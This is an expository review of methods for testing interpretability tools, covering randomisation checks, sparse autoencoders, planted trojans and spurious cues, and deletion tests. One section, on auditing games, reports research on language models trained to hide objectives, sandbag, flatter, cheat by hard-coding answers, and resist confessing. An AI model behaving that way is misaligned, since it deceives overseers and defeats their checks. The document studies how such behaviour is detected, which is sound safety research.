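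Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so an accurate heatmap should give the grass no importance before or after randomisation. Strong activations in the lower layers tend to remain important. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into a neuron with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution is larger at most about 3 percent of the time. In networks with skip connections, which pass activations forward past a layer, randomising one layer may barely change the output.

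Randomisation tests also ranked methods differently from another measure of faithfulness. Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each heatmap scored highest and measured the effect on the classifier's output. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, although it does worse on tests that randomise the weights.

Both groups of critics acknowledge that a method can't explain a model if its heatmaps never depend on that model. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation as a yes-or-no test of whether the heatmap responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass. Their argument about unchanged lower layers is weaker when every layer is randomised, and guided backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed even then.

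### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on activations from five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
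- a model in which random numbers replaced all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a model randomised in the same way except for its trained token embeddings
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of the embedding each time a token appeared

Most of the SAEs had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Heap and colleagues drew 100 features at random from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one.

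The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but differed more clearly in the smallest models. The control scored near chance in the largest model, which suggests that the scorer was not relying on giveaway marks like those Chen found. Such marks would probably have raised the control's score too.

The similar scores hid a difference in the kinds of features. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of its activation that fell on each token $t$ in its top examples, and then the entropy of those shares:

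$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one firing equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract concepts, but it stayed low in the random models. Features sampled from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on "trainers", "papers" and "Fest". Only the trained version had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

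Commenters in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, noted that single-token features are easy to describe and score. They also quoted a control that Bricken and colleagues ran on a one-layer model with random weights. The random model too produced many single-token features, and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or other recognisable contexts. Bricken and colleagues couldn't make sense of that second group, and concluded that training had created structure beyond what was in the text.

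Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for finding interpretable features in random networks. One is that the text already has a sparse structure, and the network preserves it. Suppose a token's representation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active concepts and the columns of $D$ are their directions. If a layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same concepts are active as before, and only their directions have changed. An SAE may therefore still find them.

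The other explanation is that random networks add sparse structure. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise. SAEs needed far fewer active features to represent the structured data equally well. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a small random network, so the network had made even the noise look fairly sparse. Passing word embeddings through a random network also made them easier to represent with few active features. Heap and colleagues left open which explanation matters more in language models. Under either explanation, an SAE can describe the random network correctly without finding anything learned in training.

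### Good reconstruction, wrong features

With artificial data, researchers can check directly whether an SAE finds the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features, each switched on independently of the others. They trained four SAE designs and measured how many of the known features each recovered. They also measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

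$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert x - \bar x \rVert^2}$$

Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the 3,200 features. This can happen because many sets of directions can describe the same points. For example, any position on a map can be given by distances north and east or by distances northeast and southeast. Explaining much of the variance therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the true directions. The sparsity penalty should favour those directions, but in this experiment the SAEs usually didn't find them.

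The fourth design, TopK, recovered features much better. It also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With each SAE set to use 100 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the others. TopK also explained the most variance, 95 percent compared with 84 to 89 percent. Reconstruction is therefore of some use as a guide, but an SAE can reconstruct well and still recover features poorly. Nobody knows how real concepts are arranged, so they may be easier or harder to recover than artificial ones.

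### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They left the language models intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the dictionary of directions. They tested three variants:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns how strongly to activate each one.
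- **Frozen encoder:** random projections determine when each feature is active, but the directions can change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can change a little, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely.

In their main comparison, the best baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The interpretability score came from a detection test on 200 random live features. The probing score measured how well the single most relevant feature could predict a concept such as a text's language or topic.

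For causal editing, they took a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaced some of the features active on "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A trained mask determined which features to replace. An ideal edit would change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leave its answer for the language as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5.

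The table gives results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Guessing, or an edit that does nothing | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

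No single variant matched the trained SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder came closest on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder came closest on causal editing. Choosing the best baseline separately for each metric is a fair way to criticise the metrics, since a metric that a random baseline can match isn't enough to show that an SAE learned real features. But it doesn't show that a single random dictionary can match a trained one on all of them.

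On causal editing, the frozen decoder achieved only about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement over doing nothing. In the other two layers tested, one in each language model, even the trained SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53, so the near-ties there mostly show that none of the methods worked well.

The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each variant had only three random seeds, so the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

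### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder produced the closest match on causal editing, and its interpretability score was 0.88 in the BatchTopK design. But it is the most contestable random baseline, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning. If $r$ is the random starting direction, training can move it to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. The new direction can therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any concept. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

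Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an arbitrary concept's direction lies within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so a soft-frozen dictionary is extremely unlikely to contain an exact copy of a given concept. But the calculation doesn't rule out rough copies, which might be enough for an edit or a recognisable pattern of activation.

They also tightened the limit. The table adds the SAE with fully frozen directions, started in the same way.

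| Minimum similarity to the random start | Largest possible learned component | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores fell little as they tightened the limit from 0.80 to 0.95. Causal editing scores fell much more when the directions couldn't move at all, though probing scores did not. This suggests that even a small learned component helps editing a great deal, but the comparison covers only one layer.

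The other variants are also only partly random, because they all learn from the activations of a trained language model. In the main comparison, the researchers also drew the frozen decoder's random directions to match the overall spread of those activations. In both decoder variants, a freely trained encoder determines when features fire, so it isn't surprising that many of those features have recognisable triggers. The frozen encoder is a stricter baseline for interpretability, and only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7 in the BatchTopK design.

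The paper's abstract concludes that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The discussion section more cautiously describes the results as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a judgment against SAEs, and the experiments on real models support this interpretation better.

### What a tie means

A tie between a trained model and a random one may mean that the metric can't detect the difference. For example, half the SAE features in a trained model might be single-token features scoring 0.95 and half abstract features scoring 0.80, for an average of 0.875. A random model might have no abstract features, with 90 percent single-token features scoring 0.95 and 10 percent meaningless features scoring 0.50. Its average would be higher, at 0.905.

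Researchers can check a metric by testing it on cases it should be able to tell apart. Heap and colleagues trained a much smaller SAE on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many features as the layer had dimensions and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than their usual SAEs, yet its autointerpretability scores were similar. The metric did detect the complete lack of consistent tokens in the control, but it seems insensitive to large differences in dictionary quality.

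The random baseline may also contain real structure. A random language model's activations still carry information about the current token, so "fires on 'trainers'" can accurately describe one of its features. Researchers can test for this by removing the suspected source of structure and checking whether the score falls, as it did when Heap and colleagues gave tokens inconsistent embeddings. They can also train an SAE directly on the token embeddings. If a feature appears both there and in a later layer, it may not reflect anything that layer learned to compute.

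The method may also add nothing. This is the most likely explanation if the metric has distinguished good features from bad ones when researchers knew the answer, the baseline had no access to the relevant structure, and the method and baseline still tied over many seeds. The evidence on SAEs doesn't meet these conditions. Trained SAEs usually beat the frozen ones, and SAEs on trained language models found abstract features that SAEs on random models lacked. But the differences in the usual scores are often small, so a high score alone is weak evidence of how much an SAE has learned.

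Researchers can also repeat the training with different random seeds, because features that reflect the network should reappear. EleutherAI, a research group, did this with SAEs of about 131,000 features and found that more than 30 percent of the features differed between them, even under a lenient definition of a match. Agreement between seeds wouldn't prove that features reflect the network, since two SAEs could both find the same single-token features in a random network. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen variants alongside any new SAE design, using several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each metric separately.

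## Tests with a planted answer

Comparing a tool's results with those from a random network can show that the results depend on training, but not that they are correct. To check correctness, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Korznikov and colleagues created such cases for SAEs by generating activations from known features. Other researchers build a flaw, an algorithm or a hidden goal into a model and count how often a tool, or a person using it, finds what they planted.

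### Triggers in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a learned rule that makes a model give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. There were four triggers of each of these kinds:

- a small picture pasted into the image, such as a smiley emoji that makes the classifier answer "bullfrog"
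- a visual style applied to the whole image, such as elephant skin, which makes it answer "ice cream"
- an ordinary object in the photograph, such as a fork, which makes it answer "cicada"

The pasted pictures and styles worked on 82 to 100 percent of new images, and the objects on 31 to 43 percent.

Casper and colleagues first ran 16 attribution methods on images containing a pasted trigger and checked whether the heatmaps highlighted it. Most methods barely beat an edge detector, if at all. The test was also easier than finding an unknown flaw, because someone looking for one wouldn't already have images that contain the trigger.

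They then tested nine tools that don't need such images because they construct pictures that push the classifier towards the wrong answer. For each tool, a separate group of 100 people saw ten of its pictures and chose which of eight possible triggers the pictures resembled. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools. The table gives the share of correct choices for the best four tools, an older trojan detector called TABOR, and all nine together. Random guessing would score 12.5 percent.

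| Pictures shown | Pasted pictures | Styles | Objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| The same, with a retrained image generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE (uses pieces of real photographs) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Feature visualisation of the output neuron | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
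| All nine tools | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

With eight options, 47 percent accuracy corresponds to knowing the answer 39 percent of the time and guessing at random the rest of the time. People using the best single tool identified the sandwich trigger 99 percent of the time but the strawberry trigger only 10 percent of the time.

The best tools missed the styles almost completely. With all nine sets of pictures, people did worse on styles than they would have by guessing, so the pictures must have suggested wrong options. TABOR did somewhat better on styles but poorly on everything else. These scores probably overstate how often people would find a trigger in practice, when they would have no list of eight candidates to choose from.

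### Known bugs and unknown cues

Attribution may do better when people know what to look for. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on images in which birds always appeared against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the backgrounds, and it sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals into "bird" and "dog" with 97 percent accuracy. The heatmaps generally gave weight to the background, so someone who already suspected this flaw could have found support for it.

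The heatmaps didn't help detect another bug, mislabeled training images. The researchers gave a tenth of the training images the wrong label, and the heatmaps for those images looked much the same as heatmaps from a classifier trained on the correct labels.

In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. They saw its predictions along with heatmaps from one of three methods. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 when the classifier was sound, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on backgrounds. Most people noticed that the background classifier's heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

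The harder case is a flaw that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images. They measured a model's reliance on a cue $c$ linked to class $j$ as

$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

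This is the share of images from outside class $j$ that the model reclassifies as $j$ when the cue is added. A model counted as flawed if the share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The table shows results for the hospital tag in hand X-rays. Each number is a structural similarity between two heatmaps, where 1 means identical.

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
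|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model's heatmap and the tag (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's heatmap and the tag (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and normal models' heatmaps on images without the tag (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the model used it (first row), but also when the model ignored it (second row), so a bright tag is only weak evidence of a flaw. The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Guided backpropagation, the best method in the first row, gave this user almost no warning.

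The gradient and integrated gradients produced fairly different heatmaps for the two models. But a user rarely has a normal model for comparison, and a difference between the heatmaps wouldn't identify the cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures such differences another way and presents a more optimistic view of whether some explanations can reveal unknown cues.

In the 2022 study, 200 people also rated whether they would recommend a model. Without an explanation, their median rating for flawed models was 4 out of 5. When people didn't know which cues might be present, the median was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. When they did know, only those using TCAV rejected the flawed models, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept the user supplies. The explanations therefore made people somewhat more cautious, but didn't help them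 find a flaw they didn't already know to look for.

### Better heatmaps without better models

Explanation-guided training tries to remove such flaws by penalising a model for heatmaps that stray from a region $m$ marked by a person:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}(\text{heatmap}, m)$$

A model could reduce the second term by changing its heatmaps without changing what it relies on. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this with pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds. They planted a feature that was correlated with the correct label (a coloured square, a type of background or a colour tint), then tested the models on images where that feature was random.

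Penalising the heatmaps raised the share of attribution that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the test images by at most 1.6 points. Another approach, which also trained the model on images with everything except the clothes masked out, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heatmaps less. The accuracy gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the training settings that did best on the same test.

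Faithfulness followed neither pattern. Dembinsky and colleagues measured it by changing pixels and checking whether the ones the heatmap scored highest affected the output most. In one setting with a planted background, training on masked images improved accuracy and made the model rely more on the clothes, but the heatmaps from all six attribution methods became less faithful.

Suppose, for example, that a model relies 90 percent on a planted square, and its heatmap puts 90 percent of the attribution there. The heatmap looks bad but is faithful. After guided training, the model relies equally on the square and the clothes, while the heatmap puts 90 percent on the clothes. The model has improved and the heatmap is more plausible, but the heatmap is less faithful because it understates how much the model still relies on the square. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that something similar happened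 with one of their models, whose heatmaps seem to have shifted towards the clothes more than its behaviour did.

### Functions and networks with known workings

Researchers can also plant a whole computation. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions that imitate parts of a network. Some do arithmetic or edit text. Others use a language model to follow a rule, such as giving a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. The tool being tested has no access to the code, so it tries inputs, observes the outputs, and then describes the function in words or writes a program that reproduces it.

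The marking depends on the type of function. For numeric functions, the tool's program $g$ must come close to the true function $f$ over inputs from −128 to 128:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]} < 0.1$$

For text functions, the program must give exactly the right output on test inputs. To grade a description in words, a language model reads it and picks which of three input–output pairs came from the function.

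A program can pass the numeric rule even if it misses an exception. Suppose $f(x) = |x|$, except that between 0 and 10 it returns values close to 64. A program that computes $|x|$ everywhere has an error of about 0.025 and passes. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore also have tools report any range where a function behaves differently. Their best tool, a language model that designed its own experiments, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. The tools often captured the general pattern but missed local details, much as a description of a neuron may cover only its strongest trigger. Newer language models would probably do better.

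FIND tests whether a tool can describe a component, but not whether it can find the relevant components in a network. To test that, researchers can use *Tracr* (2023), which translates a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The location of every step of the computation is therefore known. But these networks look artificial because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition.

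Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic networks by training them to follow a known circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the network and used interchange interventions, which run the network on one input but replace a component's activation with its value for another input. Suppose a program adds two numbers and then doubles the sum. Given 2 and 3, it returns 10. Replacing the sum with that of 4 and 5 should make it return 18. Training penalises the network if swapping the activation of the component assigned to the sum doesn't have the same effect.

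This alone doesn't stop components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for any change in the output when they swapped those components' activations. They trained their 16 main networks until each passed both checks on all validation examples. They could then score a circuit-finding tool by comparing the components it selected with the true circuit.

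The resulting ranking was clearer than earlier ones. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, clearly beat one version of subnetwork probing. A fast gradient-based method did poorly in its basic form, but a version using integrated gradients was competitive with ACDC. The networks also responded to ablation more like ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's networks did. But each performs only one small task, so they have too few features to test whether a tool can handle superposition.

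### Hidden behaviour in language models

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to discover it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in how it was graded and to conceal this objective, then gave four teams different access to it. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This result can't show how much any one tool contributed, because there were only four teams and they differed in their members as well as their access.

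*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included models that were not sandbagging, which makes it possible to detect false alarms. Two of the five models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and the other three had harmless quirks such as using double negatives. The investigators classified only one of the five correctly at first. Probes for deception, which read the model's activations, correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but also responded to the quirks. After the investigators were allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly.

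AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the audit with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, giving 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

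With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tool, at 58.0 percent, used a second language model to write many varied openings of texts for the target to continue, without examining the target's internals. The next two tools, at 53.2 and 51.6 percent, also used a second model to write prompts. SAEs provided little benefit overall. Steering the model's activations towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent, partly because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults.

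The table compares ordinary chat with the average for five tools that use the model's internals.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating discreet replies | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitating discreet replies | about 0 |
| Documents | Also penalising confessions | −3.5 points |
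| Conversations | Also penalising confessions | −3.8 points |

Interpretability tools therefore helped with the easiest group of models but were not decisive overall. They did help in particular cases, such as a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI policy. But two of the prompting tools led to 15 successes on the same model.

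A tool can also give the agent a useful clue that the agent doesn't use. For a model that cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use such clues better. The results therefore measure how useful the tools were to this agent, which is a stricter test than whether the tools provided relevant information.

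### Feature visualisations that show something else

Researchers can also plant a false explanation to see whether a tool returns it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered image classifiers so that synthetic images optimised to activate a unit showed something unrelated to what the unit normally responds to, such as a likeness of the Mona Lisa. The alteration lowered one classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, produced misleading images without changing the network's architecture and proposed a defence.

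Few developers are likely to sabotage their own networks this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unaltered one. If a synthetic image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In roughly the first two-thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the activations for the synthetic image were no more similar to those for cat photographs than to those for photographs of other things. The similarity increased only in the later layers.

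They also proved that an image showing what activates a unit most strongly can't, in general, guarantee accurate predictions about its other responses. Suppose two units both reach their maximum of 1 on the same image and their minimum of 0 on another. On a photograph of a dog, one could have an activation of 0.1 and the other 0.9, and you couldn't predict this difference from the two extreme images.

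The proof rules out a guarantee, but synthetic images can still be useful. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw them predicted a unit's responses better than chance, but less well than people who saw photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer has even less reason to rely on the images alone.

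### When a planted answer is too easy

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted fact may be simpler than one a model learns in ordinary training, or stored differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, which could make trojans easier to find than real bugs. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief training on a narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model. The method of planting also affected their results. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent of audits of the hardest.

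*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) notes that a planted cue must also be prominent enough for the model to learn and still look natural, though these demands conflict. It also criticises studies that show people only inputs containing the bug, because in practice people have to find those inputs first.

The usual reply is that failing an easy case is still informative. To see how far this goes, suppose researchers want to know whether a tool would be useful on real flaws. A test result changes the odds as follows:

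$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{useful tool})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{useless tool})}$$

If useful tools pass an easy planted test 90 percent of the time and useless ones pass 60 percent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a tool is useful by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, while a failure divides them by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. The heatmaps' poor performance at marking a clearly visible trigger is therefore strong evidence against those methods, at least for finding flaws of that kind, while success on a Tracr network is only weak evidence in a method's favor.

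The reply works only if the planted case is easier than the real one. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained directly to underperform may be harder to detect than models that learn to do so by accident, and some of the AuditBench models had extra training to resist questioning. If useful tools pass a hard test 30 percent of the time and useless ones 10 percent, a failure reduces the odds that a tool is useful by less than a quarter, while a pass triples them. Researchers usually don't know whether the planted case is easier or harder, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing a tool on models trained in many different ways.

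## Removing or changing what an explanation names

Most models have no planted answer to check an explanation against, but researchers can still change what the explanation names and see whether the output changes as it should. If a heatmap marks a dog's ears as the reason for the answer "dog", covering the ears should lower the score for "dog". If a feature is labeled "Texas", replacing it with a feature for California should change the model's answers about Texas. These tests measure faithfulness more directly than ratings do, because the result comes from the model and not from a reader's impression, but changing only what the explanation names is difficult.

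### Deleting and inserting words

Suppose a model gives the review "slow but truly wonderful" a 0.90 probability of being positive. An attribution tool ranks the words by importance as "wonderful", "truly", "but", "slow". A deletion test removes the words in that order. An insertion test starts with an empty text and adds them in the same order, each in its original place.

| Words removed or added | Text left after deletion | Probability | Text after insertion | Probability |
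|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | slow but truly wonderful | 0.90 | (nothing) | 0.50 |
| 1 | slow but truly | 0.40 | wonderful | 0.88 |
| 2 | slow but | 0.35 | truly wonderful | 0.93 |
| 3 | slow | 0.25 | but truly wonderful | 0.92 |
| 4 | (nothing) | 0.50 | slow but truly wonderful | 0.90 |

If the ranking is right, the probability should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which introduced both tests for images, therefore scored a method by the area under each curve. In this example, the areas are 0.43 for deletion, where lower is better, and 0.86 for insertion, where higher is better. The opposite ranking would get 0.86 for deletion and 0.43 for insertion.

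Some explanations pick out a set of words instead of ranking them all. For these, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) proposed two measures in *ERASER*. If $r$ is the chosen set and $f$ is the model's probability for its original answer, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone})$$

For "truly wonderful", comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.93 = −0.03. High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on these words, and a sufficiency near or below zero means they were enough by themselves. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. For example, in "wonderful, simply wonderful", either "wonderful" is probably enough for a positive answer, but removing just one would change little.

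### Inputs the model has never seen

The drop to 0.40 may come from losing the word "wonderful", or partly from the broken ending, since people don't write reviews that read "slow but truly". Images have the same problem. A network trained on ordinary photographs may do badly wherever grey squares are placed, because its training included no images with squares over them. A method can then score well by placing the squares where they disrupt the network most. Researchers can use black, the average colour or a blur instead of grey, but each choice gives a different curve.

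Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to remove this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
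4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, so a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar input. Retraining made a large difference. Even after the researchers blanked out 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, a retrained network still classified more than 60 percent of the photographs correctly. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random choice at identifying important pixels. Some methods that combine many noisy copies of a heatmap did much better.

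But ROAR tests a newly trained network, not the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose every cat in the training photographs wears a red collar, and the original network looks only at collars. A faithful heatmap marks the collar. Once the collars are removed, the new network learns to recognise ears instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful heatmap scores badly. Accuracy can also stay high because of the blanking itself. If a method blanks out exactly the shape of a bird, the new network can learn to recognise the outline of the hole. ROAR is therefore better evidence of where a dataset holds unique information than of what a given model uses.

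People also disagree about what a deletion test ought to reward. Suppose one sensor records temperature plus electrical noise, and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. Deleting the second reading harms the predictions, although that reading has no statistical link to the temperature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and pixel flipping (a deletion test for images) for giving importance to such inputs. The criticism is fair if a doctor will take a high score to mean that a measurement is a sign of the disease. But the high score is correct as a description of the model, because the model does use the second reading.

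### A limit on what attribution scores can tell

A common use of attribution is to predict what would happen if an input changed, for example whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can't guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing. The theorem covers any method with two properties:

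- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the gap between the output and its average over a baseline, such as the training data (Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy).
- **Linearity:** if a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around its present value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range the user is asking about. Its second assumption is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the present value and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

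Suppose a user looks at the scores and decides between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the output rises with income here" and "the output falls". Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst model that fits. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

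Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule based on the scores can beat that trade-off.

A model whose only input is income shows why. Completeness forces the score for income to be the output for this applicant minus the average output. Two models can both return 0.5 at an income of €30,000 and average 0.5 over all applicants, even if the probability of approval rises around €30,000 in one and falls in the other. Differences at much higher and lower incomes keep the averages equal. Income scores zero in both models, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether earning more would help. The proof uses linearity to extend this result to models with many inputs.

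This result concerns the worst case, which trained networks may not reach, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical cases. They proved that, for one very simple family of curves, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the curve between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and asked whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on both questions. Simpler local methods, such as the gradient, could do better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

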